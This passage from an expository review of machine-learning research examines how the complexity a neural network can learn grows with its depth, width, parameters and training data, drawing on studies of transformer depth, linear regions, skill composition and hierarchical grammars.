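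That condition is necessary but not sufficient. A short program may take impractically long to run, or need more working memory or successive steps than the learner has. Training may also fail to find it. Modern encryption depends on the difficulty of finding such programs: a short program with a 128-bit key can produce billions of bits that look random, and nobody without the key has a practical way to discover the rule. To a learner, such data effectively have no pattern, even though their description length is tiny.

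Networks can also fail on patterns that are easy to find and take up very little space. In *ROTE*, Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026) trained 640 small networks to continue sequences made by repeating a pattern of letters. They controlled each pattern's complexity, measured as the number of codes a standard compression method produced for it, from 10 to 90. Each network trained on many repetitions of a pattern and then had to produce the next 100 letters, with its own output fed back as input.

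Average error rose from 0.3% for the simplest patterns to 9.9% at 70 codes, then fell somewhat at 90. Network size did not explain which networks did best. A recurrent network, which reads letters one at a time and updates a small memory, had about 150,000 parameters and continued the pattern perfectly in 92.5% of runs. The standard transformer had 3.7 million parameters and did so in 61%. Even the longest patterns contained no more than about a thousand bits, so the transformer had far more capacity than it needed to store them. Chen and colleagues caution that they did not tune the transformer for the task, and that continuing a pattern the network has already seen doesn't test whether it can discover a new rule.

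Extra capacity can let a network memorise its training data instead of learning the rule. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text memorised individual passages at first, and began to predict unseen text better only once the training data exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that a network without room for every passage has to reuse information across passages, which favours general patterns. On a fixed amount of data, a larger network reaches that point later or not at all, so developers who want it to learn rules may need to increase the data as well.

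### How much of the world is fact

Most real tasks need both rules and facts. A doctor reasons from general principles but also has to know which drugs interact, and no short rule generates the whole list. How quickly the complexity a learner can handle grows with its capacity therefore depends on how many new facts appear as a task gets larger.

For written language, one proposed answer is Hilberg's hypothesis. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Shannon's measurements of how well people could guess the next letter of an English text. The amount of new information per letter seemed to keep falling as the preceding text got longer. In its general form, the hypothesis puts the information in a text of n letters at about

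h × n + A × n^β,

where h and A are constants and β lies between 0 and 1. The first term covers details that remain unpredictable however much text has come before. The second covers information that later text keeps drawing on, which a reader can learn and reuse. Hilberg's own version set h to zero and β to about 0.5, on thin evidence. Later work with compression programs found similar exponents in several languages, although the value depends on the program.

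A toy model, the Santa Fe process, shows how such a law can arise. It has an endless numbered list of facts, each settled by a coin flip. A text is a series of statements that each pick a fact and give its value. Some facts come up constantly and others very rarely, with frequencies that follow a power law. The text repeats many facts, but as its length n increases, it keeps mentioning new ones, and the number of distinct facts mentioned grows as n^β.

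If language works this way, no fixed capacity is ever enough to store everything that would help predict it, but the shortfall grows slowly. With β at 0.5, a text 100 times as long contains only 10 times as many reusable facts. Since storage is linear, doubling capacity would quadruple the length of text whose facts a model could hold. This growth is faster than the linear growth for a plain list of facts but far slower than exponential, and the advantage disappears as β approaches 1. The same long tail appears in theories that explain loss curves by rare skills.

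The hypothesis cannot establish how much of the world is irreducible fact. If the coin flips in the toy model were actually binary digits of π, a short program could generate them all, but ordinary compression programs would shrink them no more than real coin flips. Some of what now looks like a list of facts may follow from rules nobody has found. Drug interactions, for example, follow at least partly from chemistry. A model can also look facts up in an external database, which moves them to cheaper hardware without reducing the number of bits that must be stored.

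Evidence from tasks other than language is scarce. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) give a safety argument for a hypothetical AI design, which assumes that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They checked this assumption against a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. They measured environment size by the number of values that describe the situation at each moment, and memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer. For each of ten tasks, they picked the narrowest network among the neural-network entries that scored above the median.

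| Values describing the situation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of narrowest successful network | 20 | 8 | 24 | 64 | 64 and 128 | 64 and 110 | 400 and 1,600 |

Larger environments tended to go with wider networks, but the ten data points don't determine how the two are related. A power law, with width growing as roughly the 1.7 power of environment size, fits about as well as an exponential in which each extra value adds 19% to the width. Under the power law, the environment size a network can handle would grow as about the 0.6 power of its width, while under the exponential it would grow only as the logarithm of the width.

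The choice of networks is a bigger problem. Leaderboard entrants wanted high scores and had little reason to find the narrowest network that would work, so the widths may mostly reflect habit. Width also leaves out depth and understates how fast the number of parameters grows. The two tasks with 24 values use the same walking robot, one on easy ground and one with obstacles, yet their network widths differ by a factor of four. Cohen and colleagues write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter", and suggest comparing pairs of environments in which one strictly contains the other.

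## How added layers can double the length of problem solved

A short rule can take many steps to apply, and a transformer can take only as many successive steps as it has layers. In one game, a ball lies under one of five cups in a row, and a dealer makes eight moves, each rearranging the cups in full view. The rule for following the ball is the same for every move, so a longer game doesn't need a longer rule. But someone who follows the ball one move at a time needs eight successive steps. If each layer of a network handles one move, the number of moves the network can follow grows only linearly with its depth.

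A faster method combines the moves before looking for the ball. Two moves in a row amount to one rearrangement. If the first takes the cup in position 2 to position 5, and the second takes the cup in position 5 to position 1, together they take the cup in position 2 to position 1. Working this out for all five positions replaces two moves with one, and a network can do this for several pairs at the same time.

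| Layer | Stretches of moves it combines | Moves each result covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 8 |

Four layers would cover 16 moves, and ten would cover 1,024. In general, L layers cover 2^L moves, so the length of problem the model can handle grows exponentially with depth.

This works because how the moves are grouped doesn't affect the result, so a layer can combine moves 5 and 6 without knowing where the ball was after move 4. A combined move also takes no more room to describe than a single one, since five cups have only 120 possible orders no matter how many moves produced them. Combining eight moves takes seven combinations whether they are done in pairs (four, then two, then one) or in order. Working in pairs takes fewer steps in sequence because many combinations happen at once, which suits transformers, since each layer processes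 all tokens in parallel.

### What logarithmic depth is enough for

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this method on every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time and updating its state after each. In the cup game, the ball's position is the state and the moves are the symbols. Each symbol maps old states to new ones, and the network combines neighbouring maps just as it combines neighbouring moves.

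Their main construction is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly. For a string of n symbols it runs a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then nine final layers. Longer strings need more passes but no more parameters. An ordinary transformer, with separate parameters in every layer, can do the same job with

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Four more layers double the length of string it can handle. At a fixed width those four layers always add the same number of parameters, so handled size grows exponentially with parameters as well as with depth. The proof does assume that the network's numbers have enough digits to tell all the positions in the string apart, which takes about log n bits.

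By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for strings of 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives lengths of 107 and about 440,000 for the same numbers of layers because it leaves out the rounding.

They also proved a result for graph connectivity. The input lists the direct connections among n points, and the network must decide whether a route leads from one given point to another. It records which pairs of points are at most one step apart, then at most two, then at most four, and so on. A route of at most four steps exists between two points if some midpoint lies within two steps of both. Each doubling takes two layers, and the whole construction takes 18 + 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion.

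These figures make the network look more powerful than it is, because depth is only one of the resources it needs. The network has to check every possible midpoint for every pair of points, so for n points the construction adds n³ padding tokens, blank tokens that serve as workspace. For 128 points that is 2.1 million tokens. For 2.1 billion points it is about 10^28, far more than any computer could store. Doubling the number of points multiplies the padding by eight and, since standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, the comparisons by about 64. The number of points the network can handle therefore grows exponentially with depth, but only as the cube root of the number of padding tokens. An ordinary program that explores outwards from the starting point needs far less total work, although it may need many more successive steps.

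Regular languages take less compute because the string itself provides enough tokens. Every token passes through every layer, though, so compute still grows somewhat faster than the length of the string. The exponential relation holds for depth and parameters, but not for inference compute.

### Why width is a poor substitute for depth

The theorem on width uses a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if it can be solved by circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input size, while the longest path from input to output stays within a fixed number of gates. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Multiplying two long numbers, for example, is in TC0.

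Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0, even if its width or its number of padding tokens grows as a fixed power of the input length n. To solve a problem outside TC0 at every length, a fixed-depth transformer would need a width that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The cup game is probably outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. If the game were in TC0, the two classes would be the same, and most computer scientists believe they differ. The four-cup game is known to be in TC0, which is why researchers test networks on five cups. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives chess as another example, because tracking the board is just as hard when the moves are written in certain notations.

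*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, also by Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), identifies exactly which problems a slightly idealised transformer can solve with different amounts of padding and depth. With fixed depth and padding that grows polynomially with the input length n, transformers can solve all the problems in TC0 and no others. If the depth also grows as log n, they can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits solve in logarithmic depth. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as workspace and looping as sequential depth, and no polynomial amount of padding makes up for missing depth.

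A transformer can also add sequential computation by writing out intermediate steps before answering, but if it writes only about log n intermediate tokens, it stays within TC0.

### Measurements on trained networks

To find out what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary, non-looped transformers on a version of the cup game called A5. Each symbol is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. At every position in the sequence, the network had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far.

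They used 100 million sequences and defined handled length as the last position at which a network was at least 95% accurate. One set of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The handled length n fitted depth d and width w as follows:

d = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 × log₂ w − 41.7

Adding about five layers doubled the length of problem the model could solve, while doubling the width added about seven symbols. Both fits give a length of 23 for 6 layers of width 512, the only shape they share. The table includes rough parameter counts from the transformer formula 12 × L × d², where L is the number of layers and d is the width.

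| Layers | Width | Parameters | Handled length from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 19 million | 23 |
| 24 | 512 | 75 million | 313 |
| 6 | 128 | 1.2 million | 9 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 75 million | 30 |

Increasing depth from 6 layers to 24 quadrupled the parameters and multiplied the sequence length the network could handle by more than 13. Increasing width from 128 to 1,024 multiplied the parameters in each layer by 64 and the length by about 3.5. The two largest networks have the same number of parameters, yet the deeper one handles sequences ten times as long. On this task, the length a network can handle grows exponentially with parameters added as depth and only logarithmically with parameters added as width, so a scaling law based on total parameters would miss the main effect.

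The fits are good, accounting for 93% of the variation in the depth series and 98% in the width series, but they cover a limited range. A power law in which length grows as about the 1.9 power of depth would match the depth fit at both ends of that range, but would give 85 symbols instead of 55 at 12 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal don't report how well such a curve fits. The case for an exponential rests partly on the theorem, whose four layers per doubling are close to the measured 4.8. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained each model shape several times and kept the best result, so the fits describe what training can achieve when it goes well.

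Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found the same pattern in a task called hop_k. The network reads a string of letters, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last letter, and moves to the letter that followed it. It does this k times, each time starting from the letter it just reached. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a, and the previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

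A transformer can solve this seemingly sequential task with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Once every position has a pointer one hop back, the next layer can follow two pointers in a row to get a two-hop pointer, and each later layer can double the distance again. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 500,000 to 5 million parameters on strings of 100 letters, with k from 0 to 16. Networks with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16, which was the largest k in training, so the limit for six layers may be higher. The attention patterns in the trained networks closely matched the intermediate pointers, which is good evidence that the networks had learned the doubling method.

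Sanford and colleagues also proved that hop_k requires logarithmic depth unless the network is very wide. Their proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about computing clusters in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. According to the conjecture, the number of rounds such a cluster needs to tell one large ring of points from two smaller rings is proportional to the logarithm of the large ring's size. A transformer layer does roughly the work of one round.

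Other designs cannot use the shortcut as efficiently. To solve hop_k, a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a very large memory, and a one-layer transformer needs either k written intermediate steps or a very large width. However, recurrent networks have an advantage in the cup game. They take another step for every token, so they can follow the ball through a game of any length without extra layers.

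### Problems that resist doubling

Doubling fails when the combined effect of many steps has no short description. Suppose a network must work out the output of a large electronic circuit from its wiring diagram and input values. To evaluate the second half before finishing the first, it would need a summary of how the second half responds to every signal that could reach it. If 100 wires cross the middle, there are 2^100 possible signals, which is too many to list in a table. Some circuits have a shorter summary, but nobody knows a general way to find one.

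Circuit evaluation is complete for P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input size. P's complete problems are the hardest in the class to speed up by working in parallel. If a method could solve one of them in logarithmic depth with a polynomial amount of hardware, every problem in P could be solved in depth at most some fixed power of log n. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. Another complete problem is deciding whether a set of if-then rules, each of which may have several conditions, can all be true together. Reasoning from rules can thus be much harder to do in small depth than following a single chain of links.

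The number of facts a network must store also limits what added layers can do. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task that alternates k rearrangements given in the input with k hidden ones that the network has to learn. A transformer needs only log₂ k + 1 layers for this, but in their construction the width grows slightly faster than k. Some growth in parameters is unavoidable, because the network has to store k unrelated hidden rearrangements. If the same few hidden rearrangements recur throughout, the width can stay much smaller. Added depth therefore lets problem size grow exponentially with the number of parameters only when longer problems reuse the same rules and facts.

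### Linear regions and the folding argument

An older argument for depth is based on the number of pieces in the function a network computes. If the nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero, the network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. With more regions, the network can compute a more complex function.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that the largest possible number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. They compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. After three folds, one hole punched through the stack leaves eight holes in the unfolded sheet. Similarly, one layer can send many separate regions of the input to the same place, and whatever later layers do there applies to all of them.

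Adding two functions with a and b linear pieces gives at most a + b pieces, but feeding one into the other can give a × b. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) applies this to a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its input range and falls back to 0 over the second half. Chaining k copies of this function, with each copy's output used as the next one's input, produces a zigzag with 2^(k−1) peaks. Each copy adds only two layers of two nodes, where a node is a unit that computes one of a layer's values. With k = 43, a network of 86 such layers correctly labels 8.8 trillion evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with two layers gets at least a sixth of them wrong, even with 524,288 nodes in each layer. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the result to comparisons between deep networks,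 showing that some networks with about k³ narrow layers compute functions that a network with about k layers cannot approximate without around 2^k nodes.

The number of regions is a poor measure of what a network has learned, for the same reason the number of positions was a poor measure in Hex. All the peaks in the zigzag are copies of one fold, so a very short program can describe them.

Trained networks also come nowhere near the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that a network with random starting parameters has, on average, a number of regions that depends on its total number of nodes and hardly at all on how many layers they form. Over a given volume of input space, the average is at most proportional to

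(T × number of nodes)^m / m!

where m is the number of input values and T is a constant that depends on how the parameters start out. They then counted regions during training. A network with three layers of 32 nodes should have about 96 regions along a straight line through the input space, one for each node, whereas Telgarsky's bound allows up to 262,144. The count stayed close to 96 when the network learned to recognise handwritten digits. It rose only slightly when the researchers scrambled the labels so that the network had to memorise them, a task for which extra regions would help.

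Hanin and Rolnick's explanation is that a node creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input changes. That requires either very steep functions or closely coordinated parameters, and ordinary training rarely produces either. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that small changes to the parameters don't destroy the regions, so parameter settings that produce exponentially many regions are not isolated cases. But they acknowledged that the chance of reaching such a setting could be very small.

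### Whether training finds the shortcut

The networks trained on A5 and hop_k learned to use their depth, in contrast to Hanin and Rolnick's result. One likely reason is that both experiments included short problems in the training data. Sanford and colleagues mixed all values of k. Merrill and Sabharwal found that training directly on long A5 sequences didn't work, so they started with sequences of length 2 and kept doubling the length. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that Merrill and Sabharwal's proof addresses whether a solution exists, but not whether a network can learn it.

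Wang and colleagues proved that the choice of training examples can exponentially change how much data or computation a learner needs. Their result covers learners that work from approximate averages over the data, a standard simplified model of how neural networks train. If such a learner sees only problems with all k hidden rearrangements, either the number of examples or the amount of computation it needs grows exponentially with k. A learner that has worked out every hidden rearrangement but one still does little better than guessing, so partial progress produces almost no signal. If the training data includes problems of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, the examples and computation needed grow only polynomially, whether the learner sees the problems in order of difficulty or all at once.

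Learning is also demanding when the problems use ordinary facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 networks on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They then asked questions that chain several facts, such as who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. The networks had to answer without writing out the intermediate names. The links in the chain were stored in the networks' parameters, whereas in A5 and hop_k they appear in the prompt.

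In the larger version, with 500 people and 20 kinds of relation, the networks learned to chain two facts from 20,000 example questions. They needed ten times as many examples for three facts and a hundred times as many for four.

| Facts to chain | Example questions needed | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
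| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

The change was abrupt, as accuracy was only 6.3% with half as many examples of four-fact questions. Yao and colleagues attributed the need for more data to the number of possible combinations of relations, which rises 20-fold with each extra fact. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the networks learned four-fact questions from the original 20,000 examples. They describe the growth in required data as exponential. Three chain lengths are too few to establish that firmly, but the smaller version, with 250 people and 10 relations, showed a similar pattern, with factors of 5 and 20.

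The networks here looked up one person at a time instead of doubling. When Yao and colleagues altered the activity inside a trained network, they found that it looked up the first person in the earliest layer, the next in the second and third layers, and so on. This method needs depth proportional to the number of facts, but the network has to carry only one name from layer to layer, whereas doubling would require it to work out "the teacher of the instructor" for everyone at once.

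Yao and colleagues also proved that depth must sometimes grow linearly with the number of facts in the chain, if the attention pattern does not depend on whom the question is about. The minimum for k facts is k / (8pdH) layers, where p is the number of bits per value, d is the width and H is the number of attention heads, the parallel attention units in each layer. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, this is one layer for every 1.2 million facts. The bound is too weak to explain how networks this size behave, so the evidence for linear growth comes from the experiments.

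Presenting easier questions first reduced the data needed for three facts from 10 times the original amount to 2 times, and for four facts from 100 times to 5 times. Simply mixing in the easier questions helped much less. The theorem of Wang and colleagues might suggest otherwise, but their task and network differ.

Looping reduces the need for data further. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that pass repeatedly through the same four layers. A looped transformer can retrieve its stored facts on every pass, whereas in an ordinary transformer, later layers cannot retrieve a fact stored only in the early layers. They used 15,000 questions for each chain length and moved on to longer chains once the network reached 95% accuracy. The networks needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts, but then extended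 the rule to chains of 19 facts with little further training. The exponential growth in data that Yao and colleagues found therefore does not apply to all chained reasoning.

The longest chain the looped networks could learn still did not double with each added pass. Networks trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 facts, and those trained with eight learned chains of up to 16, or about two facts per pass. Running more passes after training raised these limits to 17 and 24, but running too many made the answers worse.

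Extra layers can also go unused. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), networks with 16 and 32 layers were no better at logical deduction than one with 8 layers until the researchers added a "corrective" objective to the training. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of large language models that concluded deeper models do not use their additional layers for more complex computation. Developers train those models mainly on ordinary text, which rarely presents a problem at length 2, then 4, then 8.

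## How combining learned parts multiplies the problems covered

Depth lets a network apply more steps in a row. Extra capacity can also hold more skills, and a learner may be able to combine each new skill with all the ones it already has. The number of ways to choose k skills from s is

C(s, k) = s! / (k! × (s − k)!),

so 1,000 skills give about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four.

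For a fixed k, the number of k-skill combinations grows as a power law in the number of skills. Doubling the number of skills gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples, but going from 1,000 skills to 1,001 adds only 0.2% to the number of pairs. Growth is exponential only if the learner can combine any number of its skills at once, because s skills have 2^s subsets and each new skill doubles that number.

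To cover these combinations, the learner must solve ones it has never practised. If it had to practise and store each one separately, they would fill its memory like any other list of facts. It therefore needs to learn each skill in a form that works with any other, along with a general procedure for combining skills.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, showed that an ordinary network can do this. Each task was itself a small neural network, made by adding up a few parameter tables, or modules, from a set of M. The learner received an input and a description of the chosen modules, and had to predict the small network's output. They proved that the number of nodes the learner needs grows only linearly with M. The proof covers tasks that combine any number of modules, provided the weights given to the modules add up to at most 1, so the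 number of tasks can grow as 2^M. The parameters of a fully connected network can grow as the square of the number of nodes, but the number of tasks still grows faster than any power of the parameter count.

Trained networks came close to this ideal. With 16 modules, combined up to three at a time, the learner's predictions on unseen combinations were almost perfect. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. However, every module had to appear somewhere in training, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. The tasks were also easy in that a task with ten modules requires adding up more tables than a task with two, but no more steps in sequence.

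### A theory of skill combination and its test

The best-known theory of how skill combination improves with scale dates from 2023. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) start from the scaling law fitted to Chinchilla's training runs, in which a model with N parameters and D training tokens has a loss of

1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The rest is excess loss, which roughly halves when N and D both grow tenfold.

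The theory then makes two main assumptions. First, understanding any passage of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list. Second, multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and its average error on them closely tracks its excess loss. A model with low excess loss therefore misunderstands few passages. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to show that those passages can be concentrated on only a small share of the skills.

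The argument extends to combinations of skills by grouping passages together. If a model misunderstands 5% of passages, it makes a mistake in at most 10% of random pairs of passages. If its error halves, at most 5% of pairs contain a mistake, so the model has the same guarantee for pairs of skills that it previously had for single skills. In general, dividing the excess loss by k gives combinations of k skills the guarantee that single skills had before. Each tenfold increase in both parameters and data halves the excess loss, which doubles k.

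| Parameters and data, each multiplied by | Training compute multiplied by | Skills combined, k | Combinations of k from 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 50 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4 | 4.2 × 10^14 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 8 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

The number of skills combined grows as about the 0.3 power of parameters and the 0.15 power of training compute. The number of combinations grows much faster. By the last row it far exceeds the number of tokens in any training set, so most combinations cannot have appeared in training. These are lower bounds, and they apply only up to the number of skills that a single passage requires.

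The bundling step is the weakest part of the argument as an account of how skills combine. The bundled passages can be unrelated, so a model could pass the test by using one skill in the first passage and another in the second. The theory deliberately does not specify what combining skills involves, and it covers only text like the training data.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested more directly how well models combine skills. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. A model had to write a sensible text on a random topic, using k random skills in at most k − 1 sentences. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model got full marks in at least one of three attempts.

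| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

At a 50% threshold, GPT-3.5 could combine two skills and GPT-4 could combine four. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used combinations of skills and topic that were absent from its training data. This is good evidence that models can go beyond the combinations they have seen, but it barely tests the predicted doubling, because OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its models. Meta's three LLaMA-2 models shared a training set, so only their parameters grew, while the theory requires more data as well. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters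 improved results a lot on pairs of skills but very little on triples.

Training can change these scores without adding any parameters. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4, each using one to three skills. When they tested it on skills from other categories, its success rate rose from 4% to 37% with three skills and from 1% to 9% with four, but reached only 2% with five.

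Later experiments, mostly using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, suggest that learning the parts is often not enough to solve problems that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but the gains almost never carried over to problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models could progress from two-part chains of algebra problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if they had first studied two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models had all the individual skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier result in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

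Training on combinations works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems improved on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 58% to 78%. The smaller model with this training beat the larger one without it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practising skills separately may not prepare a model to combine them.

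### How much data layered structure requires

Language and images have parts within parts, as when letters form words and words form phrases. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied this structure with an artificial grammar called the random hierarchy model. The grammar replaces a class label, such as "dog", with a short sequence of symbols, then replaces each of those with a sequence of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m equally likely replacements, which act as synonyms. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and has to predict the label.

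A deep network can solve this by finding synonyms, sequences that stand for the same hidden symbol. Synonyms occur equally often with each label, so the network can identify them from enough examples. It can then treat them as one symbol and look for synonyms at the next level up. The correlation between the bottom row and the label weakens with every level in between, and each extra level multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

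Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about m^L examples per class, while two-layer networks need a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. The next table applies the formula to a grammar with eight classes, four replacements per symbol and two symbols in each replacement.

| Levels, L | Input length | Examples a deep network needs | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 512 |
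| 3 | 8 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,048 | 8.6 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.4 million | about 10^617 |

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, while the number of examples needed grows only as a power of that length, here its square. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that a deep network can learn from roughly m^L examples if it is trained one layer at a time and given the grouping of the symbols in advance. That shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture based on experiments and informal arguments.

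In these results, the input length a network could handle grows exponentially with the capacity needed to store and apply the rules, but only as the square root of the number of examples. Each added level doubles the input length. It requires one more layer and a fixed number of new rules, but four times as many examples, so a developer who added capacity in equal steps would soon run short of data.

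A different training method might remove that limit. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, studied learners that predict their own internal summaries of nearby text instead of the text itself. Once such a learner has found the hidden symbols at one level, it uses them to learn the next, so every level is as easy as the first. They proved that the number of examples needed grows as about m³, apart from logarithmic factors, however many levels there are. Predicting tokens, as language models do, takes about m^(L+1) examples. In simulations, the measured exponent of m was 3.1 for a clustering program and 2.9 for a neural network.

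With this method, the complexity a learner can handle in the artificial grammar grows almost exponentially with both capacity and the number of examples, although each example still doubles in length with every level. Unlike real language, the grammar has the same tree shape for every input, and no sequence has two meanings. The proof also doesn't cover the final step from the top-level symbols to the label.

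### Where more parameters do not help

Less orderly tasks show how much the result depends on data. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) removed every regularity except composition. In their simplest task, a random table turns the first two input symbols into a hidden intermediate symbol. A second random table turns that symbol and the third input symbol into the answer.

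A learner that detects that two pairs of symbols always lead to the same answers can generalise by substituting one pair for the other. Chang and colleagues identified the unseen inputs that such substitutions could reach from the training data. Networks did no better than chance on inputs that the substitutions could not reach. On the rest, they learned faster and more reliably when the training data supported the substitution in several contexts.

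On the two-step task, the data needed for 99% accuracy on unseen combinations grew as the number of distinct symbols to the power of 2.26, so doubling the symbols required 4.8 times as many examples. With three steps in a row, the exponent was 2.58, and doubling the symbols required six times as many. The exponents hardly changed between networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. A proof for the two-step task shows that the exponent is between 2 and 2.5 for any learner that relies only on substitution, whatever its size.

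The networks still needed far fewer examples than there are possible inputs, and the share they needed shrank as the number of symbols grew. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the possible inputs by 8 in the two-step task and by 16 in the three-step task. Much of the growth in the data the networks needed comes from the random tables, which have four times as many entries when the number of symbols doubles. Real tasks often reuse the same rule at several steps, and a learner that exploited this could need less data. But adding parameters does not make up for data that don't reveal which parts are interchangeable.

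Writing out the intermediate symbol before the answer cut the three-step exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 and made the exponents for two, three and five steps nearly equal. It did not fully solve another problem: when one input affects the answer by two routes, two pairs with the same intermediate symbol may not be interchangeable. Without written steps, networks failed to master this task even after seeing nearly every combination, and scaling to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. One network reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had learned separate versions of the intermediate symbol for different inputs.

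In vision, the variety of training data can also matter more than the amount. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that image models learned to recognise new combinations of familiar concepts when training covered more combinations, but not when it only included more images.

### Building harder problems from solved ones

A learner could produce the missing variety itself. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model solve small problems, joined its answers into solutions to larger ones, trained it on those solutions and repeated the process. The model had 14.2 million parameters throughout. Over 8 to 12 rounds, the training problems grew from grids of one room to grids of 13, from sums of 3–7 digits to 23 digits, and from strings of 6–10 symbols to 83. The model learned to solve problems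 well beyond its original range in all three tasks. When it instead trained on its own direct answers to the larger problems, it made little or no such progress on grids and addition.

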